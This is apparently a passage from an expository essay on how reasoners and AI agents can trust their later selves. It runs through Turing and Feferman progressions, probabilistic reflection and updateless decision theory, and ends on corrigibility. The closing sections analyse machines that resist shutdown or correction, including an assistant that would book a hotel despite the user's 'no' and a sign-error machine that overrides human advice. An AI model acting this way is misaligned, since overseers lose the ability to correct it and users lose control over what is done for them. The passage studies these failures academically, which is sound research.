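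He proved a surprising **completeness theorem** about sentences such as Goldbach's conjecture, which state that every number has some property that a calculation can check. Every true sentence of this kind has a proof at stage ω + 1. No single consistent theory with a mechanical list of axioms can prove them all. The theorem avoids this limit because there are many ways to describe stage ω, and different true sentences require different descriptions.

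A simplified version of the trick, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions*, needs only one stage. Let PA′ be a list containing every axiom of PA, plus 0 = 1 if some even number above 2 is not the sum of two primes. A machine can print this list by printing the axioms of PA and testing the next even number after each one. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the machine never prints 0 = 1, so PA′ has exactly the same axioms as PA.

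A mathematician who accepts the axioms of PA could add the axiom "PA′ is consistent". The new theory proves the conjecture, because a counterexample would put 0 = 1 in PA′ and make it inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, PA′ is the same list of axioms as PA, so she has apparently proved the conjecture just by assuming that theorems she already accepts are consistent. But she accepts the axioms as the axioms of PA, and she would have to know that the conjecture is true to know that PA′ is the same list.

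Turing's own construction applies the trick to the description of stage ω. A program prints a list of theories, and U is the theory that combines them all. At step n the program tests Goldbach's conjecture on the even numbers up to n. If it finds no counterexample, it prints Tₙ. Once it finds one, it prints "U + 'U is consistent'" at every step. If the conjecture is true, U is stage ω under an unusual description. If the conjecture is false, U contains a theory that proves U consistent, so U proves its own consistency and must be inconsistent. Anyone who assumes that U is consistent can therefore deduce the conjecture. This proof doesn't use the infinitely many consistency axioms in the earlier stages.

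Turing had hoped that the only part of mathematics no machine could do would be checking that a description really describes a stage. He proved that no general method can carry out this check. In the example, the check requires finding out whether Goldbach's conjecture is true, so the mathematician's unverified premise has moved from the conjecture to the description. Turing was aware of this drawback. He had wanted large ordinals (the numbers of the stages) with simple descriptions, but his theorem used small ones with artificial descriptions. He also showed that, for almost any reasonable way of describing ordinals, a sequence can't be complete if what it proves at each stage depends only on the stage's number.

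### Feferman's stronger axioms

Turing conjectured that sequences built with the soundness schema would reach every true sentence of arithmetic, including more complicated ones such as "for every number there is a larger prime p such that p + 2 is also prime". Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962. Each axiom in the schema has the form "if T proves A, then A". If T proves A, the axiom adds nothing to T. If T doesn't prove A, the axiom follows from the true sentence "no number codes a proof of A in T", which is of the same simple kind as Goldbach's conjecture. So everything that can be proved by adding the schema, however often, already follows from PA and the true sentences of that kind, and these leave some more complicated truths unproved.

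Feferman replaced the schema with **uniform reflection**, which covers all the cases of a general claim at once:

for every number n, if T proves A(n), then A(n) is true

With uniform reflection, the machine that controlled a valve could start from the fact that its system proves the pressure is safe in each individual case and conclude that the pressure is safe in every case. Feferman proved that sequences built with this principle do reach every true sentence of arithmetic, again with a suitable description of the stages.

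Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a simpler proof that makes the catch easy to see. For any sentence A of arithmetic, they construct a computable ordering of numbers that is a **well-order** if and only if A is true. In a well-order, no sequence can descend forever. Adding uniform reflection once for each place in the ordering, and once more at the end, gives a theory that proves A. But these additions form a proper sequence of stages only if the ordering is a well-order, and knowing that it is one amounts to knowing that A is true.

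Pakhomov and colleagues also worked out how long the sequences need to be. For true sentences of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …", ω + 1 stages are enough. For sentences with two more alternations of "for every" and "there is", ω² + 1 are enough. They regard Feferman's theorem as essentially a negative result, because it shows that the number of stages doesn't measure how hard a sentence is to prove. The number of stages does measure the strength of a theory if one uses only natural descriptions. *Transfinite Progressions* (Franzén, 2004) calls the theorem "a dramatic illustration of the role of intensionality in logic", meaning that what a theory proves about itself depends on how one describes it.

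One might try to avoid rigged descriptions by fixing one description for each stage in advance. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), Feferman showed that some choices of descriptions reach every truth of arithmetic. But no formula of arithmetic, and so no program, can define any of these choices.

### Does accepting a theory commit one to its soundness?

The trick with PA′ doesn't count against adding the soundness of PA under its ordinary description. Many logicians think that anyone who accepts PA should accept its soundness too. The **implicit commitment thesis** is that whoever accepts a theory is committed to its soundness, even though the theory can't prove it. Feferman similarly treated reflection principles as stating what someone already assumes in trusting the axioms.

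*Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) summarises a formal argument for the thesis. It rests on two principles about a person who accepts a theory T:

- **Reflection.** If A(n) is on the list of axioms for a range of numbers n, the person is committed to the general claim that A(n) is true for all of those numbers.
- **Invariance.** If very weak arithmetic can prove that another list of axioms yields the same theorems, accepting that list brings the same commitments.

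For each number n, T can prove "if n codes a proof of A in T, then A". If n does code such a proof, T proves A, and if it doesn't, T proves this by calculation. Adding all these sentences as axioms produces no new theorems, so by Invariance the person's commitments stay the same. By Reflection, the person is committed to the claim that all the new axioms are true. This claim implies that, for every n, if n codes a proof of A, then A is true. So the person is committed to the claim that if T proves A, then A is true. The same argument works when A is a formula about numbers, and gives uniform reflection.

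Invariance also explains why accepting PA doesn't commit anyone to the consistency of PA′. The two lists of axioms may be the same, but anyone who could prove that they have the same theorems could already deduce Goldbach's conjecture from the consistency of PA.

Walter Dean objected in 2015 that the thesis is unfair to people who have principled reasons to stop at a particular theory. William Tait, for example, held that the reasoning safe for a finitist, who does not accept infinite totalities, is exactly that of a weak theory called primitive recursive arithmetic. Adding uniform reflection to that theory gives all of PA. By the thesis, a finitist who accepted the weak theory would therefore be committed to PA, which she set out to avoid. She can reply that she accepts each axiom when she comes to it and never makes a claim about the infinite list of them, which amounts to rejecting Reflection.

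In 2019, Carlo Nicolai and Mario Piazza proposed a compromise in which everyone who accepts a theory is committed to some minimal claims, such as that its axioms are true, but any further commitment depends on why they accept it. This seems right. A person who accepts PA because she thinks its axioms describe the whole numbers has no good reason to doubt its soundness. Someone who uses a theory only because it is convenient, as an engineer might, is not committed to its soundness.

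Those who do accept the thesis can use it to test axioms. If PA is consistent, so is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", and searching its theorems for a contradiction will never expose the error. But this theory proves its own inconsistency, so adding the claim that whatever it proves is true lets one derive 0 = 1. A mathematician who accepted the theory and spelled out this commitment would therefore know that something was wrong.

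The test doesn't detect every false axiom. If ZF set theory is consistent, then PA with the axiom "ZF is inconsistent" has a false axiom, but adding uniform reflection to that theory produces no contradiction.

### Judging axioms by their consequences

Adding the assumption that the usual axioms of set theory are sound still leaves many questions open, including Georg Cantor's question of whether there is a size of infinity between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. To settle such questions, set theorists have proposed axioms that go beyond asserting the soundness of the old ones. They defend some of these new axioms as part of what "set" means, and others by their consequences.

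Russell and Alfred North Whitehead set out the second kind of argument in *Principia Mathematica* (1910). They needed the axiom of reducibility, which few people found obvious. They defended it on the grounds that many nearly certain results follow from it, that nobody knew an equally plausible way for those results to be true without it, and that nothing probably false follows from it. Kurt Gödel argued in 1947 that an axiom with enough verifiable consequences should be accepted in the same sense as a well-established theory in physics.

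Scientists judge hypotheses by this standard. Suppose a mathematician gives an axiom a probability of 30%, then finds that it implies results she has confirmed independently. By Bayes' rule, if those results had a 50% chance of being true if the axiom were false, the axiom's probability rises to about 46%. If they had only a 5% chance, it rises to about 90%. So the support depends mainly on how surprising the results would be if the axiom were false, which she has to estimate herself. She must also be able to learn what the axiom implies, which a reasoner who already knew every consequence could not do.

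Judged by its consequences, Frege's Law V would have looked like a good axiom before 1902. It implied the laws of arithmetic, and in the nine years after Frege published it, nobody had published a false consequence. But Hume's Principle was enough to derive the same laws, so their truth was no reason to believe what Law V claims beyond that principle. A mathematician who wants to count an axiom's good consequences as evidence for it therefore has to check whether a weaker axiom also implies them.

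The best modern cases involve large cardinals, which are infinities so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. In 1970 Donald Martin assumed, as a new axiom, that one of them exists, and used it to prove a theorem about infinite games. In these games two players take turns choosing numbers forever, and a rule fixed in advance determines which infinite sequences are wins for the first player. Martin proved that one of the players has a winning strategy whenever the set of winning sequences is of a fairly simple type. In 1975 he proved the result from the standard axioms alone for a large class of these games, those whose winning sequences form a Borel set, so this consequence of the new axiom could be checked without assuming it.

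No such check is available for more complicated games. Stronger large-cardinal axioms imply that one player has a winning strategy in those games too. They also imply that the projective sets, a wide class of sets of points on a line, all have a well-defined length. A rival axiom, that every set appears at some stage of a process of definition, implies that some projective sets have no well-defined length. The standard axioms don't decide between the two. Many set theorists prefer the large-cardinal axioms because they extend to complicated sets a pattern that the standard axioms establish for simple ones. Physicists also value hypotheses that extend known patterns, but they can often test the extension by experiment.

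A contradiction is still the clearest reason to give up an axiom. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed an exceptionally strong large-cardinal axiom, and in 1971 Kenneth Kunen published a proof that it contradicts the standard axioms. The proof uses the axiom of choice, and whether a contradiction follows without it is a long-standing open question. Set theorists could therefore have kept Reinhardt's axiom and given up choice, as some do to study Reinhardt's axiom. Most kept choice, which had been used for decades in other parts of mathematics.

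## An agent that trusts its later self by probability

An agent that can't prove that its later conclusions will be true may still consider them likely. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for this, called **Reflection**. If P stands for a person's probabilities now and P′ for her probabilities at some later time, then

P(A | P′(A) = r) = r

If the agent supposes that tomorrow she will be 70% sure of rain at the weekend, she should be 70% sure of it now, on that supposition.

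A Bayesian who expects to learn by conditionalization satisfies this rule. Suppose someone is about to toss a coin drawn from the bag with two fair coins and one double-headed coin. The reasoner knows that heads will raise its probability of the double-headed coin from 1/3 to 1/2 and that tails will lower it to 0. Its later probability will therefore be 1/2 exactly when the coin lands heads, and its current probability of the double-headed coin given heads is already 1/2.

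Now suppose the reasoner has taken a drug that will make it see heads whatever happens. It is sure to end up at 1/2, but this is no evidence about the coin, so it should stay at 1/3.

The standard counterexamples to Reflection work in the same way. A driver knows that after ten drinks at a party she will be 95% sure that she can drive home safely. Reflection would require her to be 95% sure of it now, while she is sober, even though she knows that the drinks will make her misjudge her evidence. A man eating spaghetti knows that in a year he will have forgotten this dinner. He has spaghetti one night in ten, so he will then think there is a 10% chance that he had it tonight. He shouldn't lower his probability to 10% now, because he has the plate in front of him and his later self will have lost that evidence.

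### What the evidence supports

Dorst (2016), in *Evidence*, applies Reflection to what a body of evidence supports, regardless of what anyone later believes. He also considers only evidence at least as informative as what the person has now. These changes resolve the driver and diner cases, but the rule still fails for people who are unsure what their evidence supports.

In Dorst's example, three engineers share the same evidence about whether a plane is safe. Lois is 50% sure it is, Mil is 70% sure and Hiedi is 90% sure. They know that at least one of them has judged the evidence correctly, but Mil isn't certain who. She leaned towards Lois's view and went as high as 70% only out of respect for Hiedi's. If she learns that 70% was the correct response, she also learns that Hiedi was wrong, so she should drop to 60%. Under Reflection, she would stay at 70%. The problem is general. Dorst uses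 a 1997 theorem by Dov Samet to show that, in finite models, only reasoners who are certain that they know exactly what their evidence supports will always satisfy Reflection.

Adam Elga proposed a repair in 2013. Mil should update the correct probabilities on the news that they are correct, and then defer to the result. This gives the right answer of 60%, but Dorst argues that Elga's rule permits too much. Suppose that the hand of an unmarked clock points at random to one of the twelve hours, and that a glimpse shows its position to within an hour. If the hand is at 2, the viewer's evidence gives 1, 2 and 3 a probability of 1/3 each, so the probability of an odd number is 2/3. In general, the evidence favours "odd" whenever the hand is on an even number and "even" whenever it is on an odd one. Elga's rule allows evidence like this, although anyone who used it to bet on odd or even would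 lose every time.

Dorst's own principle, **Trust**, is weaker than Reflection and rules out this description of the clock:

P(A | the evidence supports A to at least degree t) ≥ t

The principle must also hold when one adds any supposition to both sets of probabilities. It fails for the clock because, given that the evidence makes "odd" at least 2/3 likely, the probability of "odd" is 0. Mil can satisfy it. For example, she might consider 70% and 90% equally likely to be the correct response, and move to 60% on learning that 70% was correct or to 90% on learning that 90% was. Given that the evidence supports at least 70%, she is then 75% sure that the plane is safe. Dorst also argues that Trust holds exactly when evidence has value in the sense of Good's theorem, so people who follow it can expect to make better decisions.

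A person who trusts the evidence must also believe that her later self will still have it and judge it well before she can trust that later self. She can partly check this further premise, for instance by recalling earlier parties, but she has to judge that record with her present abilities. The driver can predict her mistake because she is sober. If she were already drunk, she might see nothing wrong with relying on her judgment an hour later.

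### A probability function that describes itself

A reasoner can apply such principles to itself only if it can form sentences about its own probabilities. For truth, however, Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't define the truth of its own sentences, because one could then construct a sentence that is true if and only if it isn't.

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that probability can come much closer to describing itself. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls their result a loophole in Tarski's theorem. They consider a function P that gives a probability to every sentence of a language, including sentences about P. It satisfies this condition for every sentence A and all fractions a and b:

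if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1

If the function gives A a probability of 0.7, it gives probability 1 to the claim that its probability for A lies between 0.69 and 0.71. The same holds for any narrower margin around 0.7. But the function need not give probability 1 to the claim that its probability for A is exactly 0.7.

That small gap is enough to avoid the paradox. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below 1/2".

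- If P(G) were below 1/2, the function would be certain that it was. But this is what G states, so P(G) would be 1.
- If P(G) were above 1/2, the function would be certain of that too. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.

That leaves only P(G) = 1/2. The function then assigns probability 1 to P(G) being between 0.499 and 0.501, but probability 1/2 to P(G) being below 1/2.

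The function can assign probability 1 to each such margin, but not to all of them holding at once. If it did, it would also assign probability 1 to the claim that the probability of G is exactly 1/2, and therefore to G being false. Countable additivity requires that if every claim in an infinite list has probability 1, so does the whole list. This function, like that of Elga's humble Bayesian, therefore cannot be countably additive.

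The proof that such a function exists uses a fixed-point theorem. The proof matches each candidate function with all the functions that would describe it correctly. The theorem guarantees that at least one candidate describes itself correctly, but it gives no method for finding one.

No program can compute the function, which gives probability 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and 0 to every sentence that arithmetic refutes. A program that calculated these probabilities even to within a quarter could always tell a theorem from a refutable sentence, and logicians have proved that no program can do that. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, an online post about the result, therefore warns that the Löbian obstacle isn't resolved until someone has a computable version and has worked out how a self-modifying agent would use it.

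In the discussion of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a reader objected that nobody had shown that the function can be defined in its own language, so the proof might still depend on a description from outside. This limits the result, because the function assigns probability 1 to many true sentences about its own values but doesn't contain a definition from which anyone could calculate them.

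### Löb's theorem without proof

The theorem prover couldn't approve a copy of itself because, by Löb's theorem, it can prove "if I prove A, then A is true" only when it can already prove A. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem fails if one replaces "I prove A" with "I give A a probability of at least 90%".

Taking A to be 0 = 1 gives a counterexample. The reasoner can prove that 0 ≠ 1, so it can prove that it gives 0 ≠ 1 a probability above 99%. It knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its denial add up to 1, so it can prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 1%. It can therefore prove the sentence "if I give 0 = 1 a probability of at least 90%, then 0 = 1", because it can prove that the condition is false. If Löb's theorem carried over, the reasoner could then prove 0 = 1.

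The original proof fails for a probabilistic reasoner at the rule that if S proves a statement, S also proves that it proves it. A reasoner that gives A a probability of at least 90% can be certain that it gives A more than any number below 90%, such as 89.9%, but it may not be certain that it gives A at least 90%. The proof needs a self-referential sentence with a fixed threshold, so it fails when the reasoner can be certain only about lower thresholds.

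One drawback of using probability, according to *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, is that some results about cooperation that rest on Löb's theorem no longer carry over directly. Copies of DupocBot, for example, cooperate because the theorem gives each a proof that the other will. The post explores a related lemma as a substitute for Löb's theorem.

### Choosing without updating

Even if Löb's theorem poses no obstacle to a probabilistic agent, the agent may not be content with itself. Many agents that conditionalize would prefer not to conditionalize. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads.

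Before the toss, an agent that would pay on heads expects to gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the agent has seen heads, paying only loses it $10, so an agent that conditionalizes and then maximises will refuse. If it can rewrite its own program before the toss, it should therefore make itself pay on heads.

**Updateless decision theory** (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this conflict. The agent asks which action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything, so it pays without having to rewrite itself. Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, responds to an observation o with the action a that has the highest value of

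E(u | I respond to o with a)

where u is the agent's utility and E is the average expected under its original prior.

UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. Pressing green both times pays $10, pressing red both times pays $5, and anything else pays nothing. If the agent thinks there is only a 25% chance that it presses green the other time, pressing green has an expected value of $2.50 and pressing red $3.75, so it presses red. UDT 1.1, from 2010, avoids this by choosing its responses to all possible observations at once.

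### When an agent leaves itself alone

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, both kinds of agent tile, meaning they do not want to change the features they would pass on. They describe their proofs as mathematical sketches.

The proof for UDT 1.1 takes a few lines. It relies on the assumption that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results depend on how it behaves and not on how it is built. Then for every plan that includes self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it and is just as good. But a UDT 1.1 agent has settled every later choice in advance, so it never has to trust anything. It therefore doesn't meet the Vingean principle, which calls for trust without exact prediction.

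Their Theorem 3 is about UDT 1.0, which makes each decision separately. It states that for every observation o and every self-modifying action m,

E(u | I respond to o with m) ≤ the highest E(u | I respond to o with a), among ordinary actions a

So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. Imagine a robot that makes one choice in the morning and another in the evening. In the morning it can solder its circuits so that it will turn left in the evening, whatever it would otherwise have decided. The theorem has five assumptions:

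- **Limited self-modification.** Each modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response can't be a further modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Soldering in a left turn is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder, given that the robot will turn left anyway. This fails if the robot has to deal with CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, because the robot could then gain by changing its code to match.
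- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** "Argmax" means the option with the highest value. The robot expects at least as much from "whichever evening turn my calculation picks out as part of the best pair of actions" as from the best pair it could name.
- **Action coordination.** The robot is certain that the turn it would choose by considering the evening alone is also part of the best pair. This rules out cases like the red and green buttons.
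- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The robot is certain that it chooses by UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what it will choose.

The proof compares six values, none of which is lower than the one before:

| What the robot evaluates | Why it is at least as good as the line above |
|---|---|
| Soldering in a left turn | |
| Pretending to solder, and turning left | They are equal, by fairness |
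| The best ordinary morning action with the best evening turn | No other pair can beat the best pair |
| The best ordinary morning action, with whichever turn the joint calculation picks | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| The best ordinary morning action, with whichever turn the evening calculation picks | They are equal, by action coordination |
| The best ordinary morning action | They are equal, because the robot knows how it will choose in the evening |

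This does meet the Vingean principle, at least formally, since the robot knows how it will decide without knowing what it will decide.

### Faith in the later choice

Demski and colleagues call Faith in Joint Argmax rather strong. The robot must either know how good its turn will be or overestimate it, though it doesn't need to know which turn it will take. They compare this to a chess player who knows how good her next move will be before she knows what it is, and concede that Faith in Joint Argmax comes close to violating the Vingean principle.

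Suppose that, by the robot's prior, a left turn is worth 60 and a right turn 50. The robot hasn't compared them yet, and it thinks there is a 20% chance that its calculation will favour right. If it thinks such a result would be a mistake, it values "whichever turn I pick" at 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58. The assumption then fails, and the robot would rather hard-wire a left turn, which is worth 60.

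But the robot might take the result as good evidence, and think that right is worth 80 and left only 40 if the calculation favours right, and that left is worth 65 if it favours left. Always turning left is still worth 60 on average, but taking the turn the calculation favours is now worth 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 80 = 68, so the robot leaves its circuits alone.

The assumption is therefore a kind of trust in the later calculation, and the driver on her way to the party would not satisfy it. The theorem shows that trust in each choice, together with the other assumptions, makes self-modification unnecessary, but it doesn't explain why an agent should have that trust. An earlier sketch, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, relied on a similar assumption, that the expected utility of "I take an action" equals that of the action the agent actually takes.

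The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues suggest using the self-describing probability function for this, but no computer can compute it. They also suspect that agents that learn will always need some limits on self-modification. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because the consequences never end.

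### Attempts to weaken the assumption

The most direct attempt is *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an online manuscript with no named author, date or sign of peer review. It lets the agent undervalue its later choice by some amount ε and shows that the agent's preference for modifying itself is then at most ε. In the first version of the robot example, ε is 2.

The manuscript then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of choice and learns what each pair of actions yields. Its average error shrinks towards zero, and so does any average advantage it sees in self-modification. But the main version of this result assumes that what the agent does in one situation carries no information about what it does in the other. Without that assumption, the agent must either settle for the best option within a limited class or commit to trying every pair of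 actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. Pretended modifications are enough for this, so the agent never has to carry out an irreversible one.

If these proofs are correct, the agent can base its trust in its later self on experience instead of faith, which is an improvement. The proofs still apply only if each pair of actions keeps the same average reward and the agent can always try again. An agent that can fall into a trap has neither guarantee, and a robot that gets only one morning and one evening can't use the method at all.

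Demski has taken another direction in a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, which he reports in *Understanding Trust project update* (January 2026). The paper drops the separate class of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain, and instead lets any action have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He calls this an incremental improvement. His writing notes (2025) trace the idea to Scott Garrabrant, who suggested letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate. *Abram Demski*, his profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, describes a 2026 project on when one logical inductor should trust another. A logical inductor is an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it computes. In the project, one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents AI progress.

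### Keeping a bad prior

An agent with a very inaccurate prior can satisfy all five assumptions of Theorem 3, because every value in the proof is an expectation under that prior. For example, the agent that pulls the left lever for 0.3 does so because it is about 99% sure that the right lever leads to hell. It assigns a value of less than 0.01 to a modification that would make it pull the right lever, so it has no reason to make that modification. Replacing the prior looks no better to the agent, because it would use the old prior to judge the behaviour the new one leads to, and by the old prior that behaviour can't be better than the best available.

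An updateless agent can act on its prior even after seeing evidence against it. Demski and colleagues describe a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those tosses, the agent should pay only if its probability of heads is below 10/11. After ten practice heads in a row, that probability is 11/12, so the agent should refuse. But Omega might instead base the agent's chance of getting the $100 on how often it would pay across all the practice results it could have seen. The agent then pays even after ten heads, because the coin is fair on average over all the biases.

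This is the right policy if Omega works that way. In most situations nothing rewards the agent for ignoring what it has seen, and UDT recommends the same actions as ordinary updating. But the agent uses its prior to decide which kind of situation it is in. If the prior wrongly makes the agent nearly certain that such an Omega is watching, the agent may keep ignoring good evidence for as long as it believes this.

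The problem is worse for an agent that is still working out what its beliefs imply. A logical inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything because it has hardly begun to calculate, so few people would want it bound by the commitments it would have made then. Demski and colleagues want such an agent to act as though it had learned from its own thinking whenever that would benefit it. They don't yet know how to achieve this, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking.

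Sam Eisenstat proposed treating the agent's whole later list of probabilities as the observation. The agent then needs probabilities for what that list will be. His conditions would allow the agent to be certain that its probabilities will never change, and it would then have given probability 0 to any change that did occur. Demski and colleagues conclude that further conditions are needed.

*Coherent Care*, a later essay by Demski, calls the need to supply a prior "a real cost" of UDT, since rival theories can work from the agent's current beliefs alone. One remedy he mentions is to treat the prior as part of the agent's state, alongside its current beliefs, so the prior could differ between decisions. The agent's earlier self would then need a reason to accept decisions based on a prior it doesn't share.

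## A machine that is unsure of its goal but sure how to learn it

The agents described so far might doubt their beliefs, but none of them doubted its goal. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from changing it, because pursuing a different goal would usually lead to worse results by the standard of its current one. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so the agent also has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

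A machine is **corrigible** if it doesn't resist correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues tried to make a machine corrigible by adding terms to its utility function. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues instead described a machine that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what that person wants, and treats the person's actions as evidence of what they want.

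### The Off-Switch Game

The machine is considering an action that is worth U to a human. She knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution for it. The machine moves first and has three options:

- **Act** without giving her a chance to intervene. This is worth U.
- **Switch itself off.** This is worth 0.
- **Wait.** The machine announces the action, and she either lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches the machine off, which is worth 0.

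*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through an example of Russell's. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the value of the booking to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. This implies a 60% chance that she would like it, with an average value of 30 if she does.

booking without asking = 10

asking first = 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

The difference of 8 is the expected loss that Alice's refusal prevents, a 40% chance of an average loss of 20.

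Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally for a rational human, who approves the action if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches the machine off. Waiting is then worth the larger of U and 0, so no other option can be better on average. If the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, waiting is strictly the best option. They compare this to Good's theorem that free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected utility, which Pettigrew used to decide when a calculation is worth doing.

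The theorem applies even to a very confident machine, but the machine gains less by asking first. If Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. A machine that is certain of U gains nothing by asking a rational human, and loses by asking one who might choose wrongly.

The machine must also see a connection between the human's choice and U. If it thinks she presses the switch at random, waiting gives it only some chance of U and some chance of 0, which can't be better than the better of the two. Between these extremes is a human who usually chooses well but makes more mistakes when less is at stake. For her, and for a machine whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive this formula:

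benefit of waiting = σ² × (average slope) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how much her chance of approving rises for each extra unit of U. A correction is a choice that overrules the machine's best guess. Suppose the mean and standard deviation are both 10. If she would approve an action worth 10 about 99% of the time, waiting beats acting by about 0.7. If she would approve it only 73% of the time, acting beats waiting by about 1.3. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool is an extreme case, since the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

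Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. In the calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

### A misheard answer

Neth first objects that a machine may not value learning. The theorem about free information assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by conditionalization. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one of them may refuse free evidence because the evidence could mislead it. Designers might want such a machine, because many people are cautious in this way.

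They could avoid that problem by choosing ordinary expected utility, but certainty about updating would be harder to justify. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so a real machine can only approximate it. A machine with an accurate model of its own hardware would expect occasional failures. Neth points out that any probability of failure, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situations. The driver who expects to judge badly after ten drinks has a similar reason not to rely on what she will think later.

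The second objection applies even to a perfect Bayesian. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants. Let ε be the chance that her answer is the opposite of what she really prefers, whichever that is. In the case where Rob is 90% sure that she would like the hotel,

asking first = 0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

This is more than 40 only if ε is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. If the chance of a misleading answer is 2%, asking first is worth 39.68, so Rob books without asking.

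Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer. If she said "no", there would be about a 16% chance that she wanted the hotel. She would gain much more from a good booking than she would lose from a bad one, so booking would still be worth about 2.8 on average, and Rob would book the hotel anyway. As Neth explains, the theorem about free information supports learning Alice's answer before choosing, whereas deferring means being bound by her answer.

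The threshold depends heavily on Rob's prior. With values from −40 to 60, Rob should ask unless the chance of a misleading answer exceeds 31%. With values from −1 to 99, a chance of about 0.01% is enough to make Rob book without asking.

One reply is that Rob is right not to defer, because if Rob has good reason to be confident, Alice's refusal probably is a mistake. Neth accepts that it looks this way if Rob's prior is reasonable. But Rob was made uncertain because nobody knows how to write down exactly what Alice wants, and a correct prior over what she wants is presumably just as hard to write down. With a strange prior, the same reasoning would lead Rob to a bad decision. A bad hotel booking does little harm, but Neth also considers a machine confident in a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange.

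This is a strong objection to the claim that uncertainty guarantees deference, but Neth leaves open that machines might defer most of the time. Designers could also require Rob to ask, which would lower the average payoff by 0.32 when ε is 2%. Rob would then defer because of the rule, not because of uncertainty about Alice.

### A sign error

Rob's model of Alice might be wrong in a way that no answer of hers could correct. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a series of small games to show this. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the Off-Switch Game.)

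In the first game, a machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ represents something about the human's preferences and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. The human knows θ and recommends an option, and the machine assumes that her recommendations are almost always right. The programmers have written the formula correctly in 90% of cases, but in the other 10% they have made a sign error, so the machine's formula for the risky option is 2 + 52θ, which gives either 2 or 54.

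The faulty machine can still learn θ from the human's recommendation. But its formula gives the risky option a value above 1 either way, so the machine always chooses that option.

| Formula | θ | Probability | Machine's choice | Worth to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | Risky | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | Safe | 1 |
| Faulty | 0 | 5% | Risky | 2 |
| Faulty | 1 | 5% | Risky, against her advice | −50 |

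The last row contributes −2.5 to the average. The other three together contribute 1.45, so the game is worth −1.05 and she would do better not to use the machine.

Suppose the risky option takes two steps and she can order a shutdown between them. If the machine treats the order only as further evidence about θ, nothing changes, because the faulty machine continues whatever θ is. More evidence can't help, as with the coin reasoner whose hypotheses left out the truth. But if the programmers hard-code the machine to shut down when told to, she can recommend the safe option and order a shutdown if the machine takes the risky one. A correct machine then earns 1 and a faulty one 0, so the game is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

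Obeying the order is only one of the conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible machine. It should also have no incentive to stop people from pressing the button, no incentive to press the button itself, and no incentive to build other agents that ignore it. Carey shows how easily patches fail one of these conditions:

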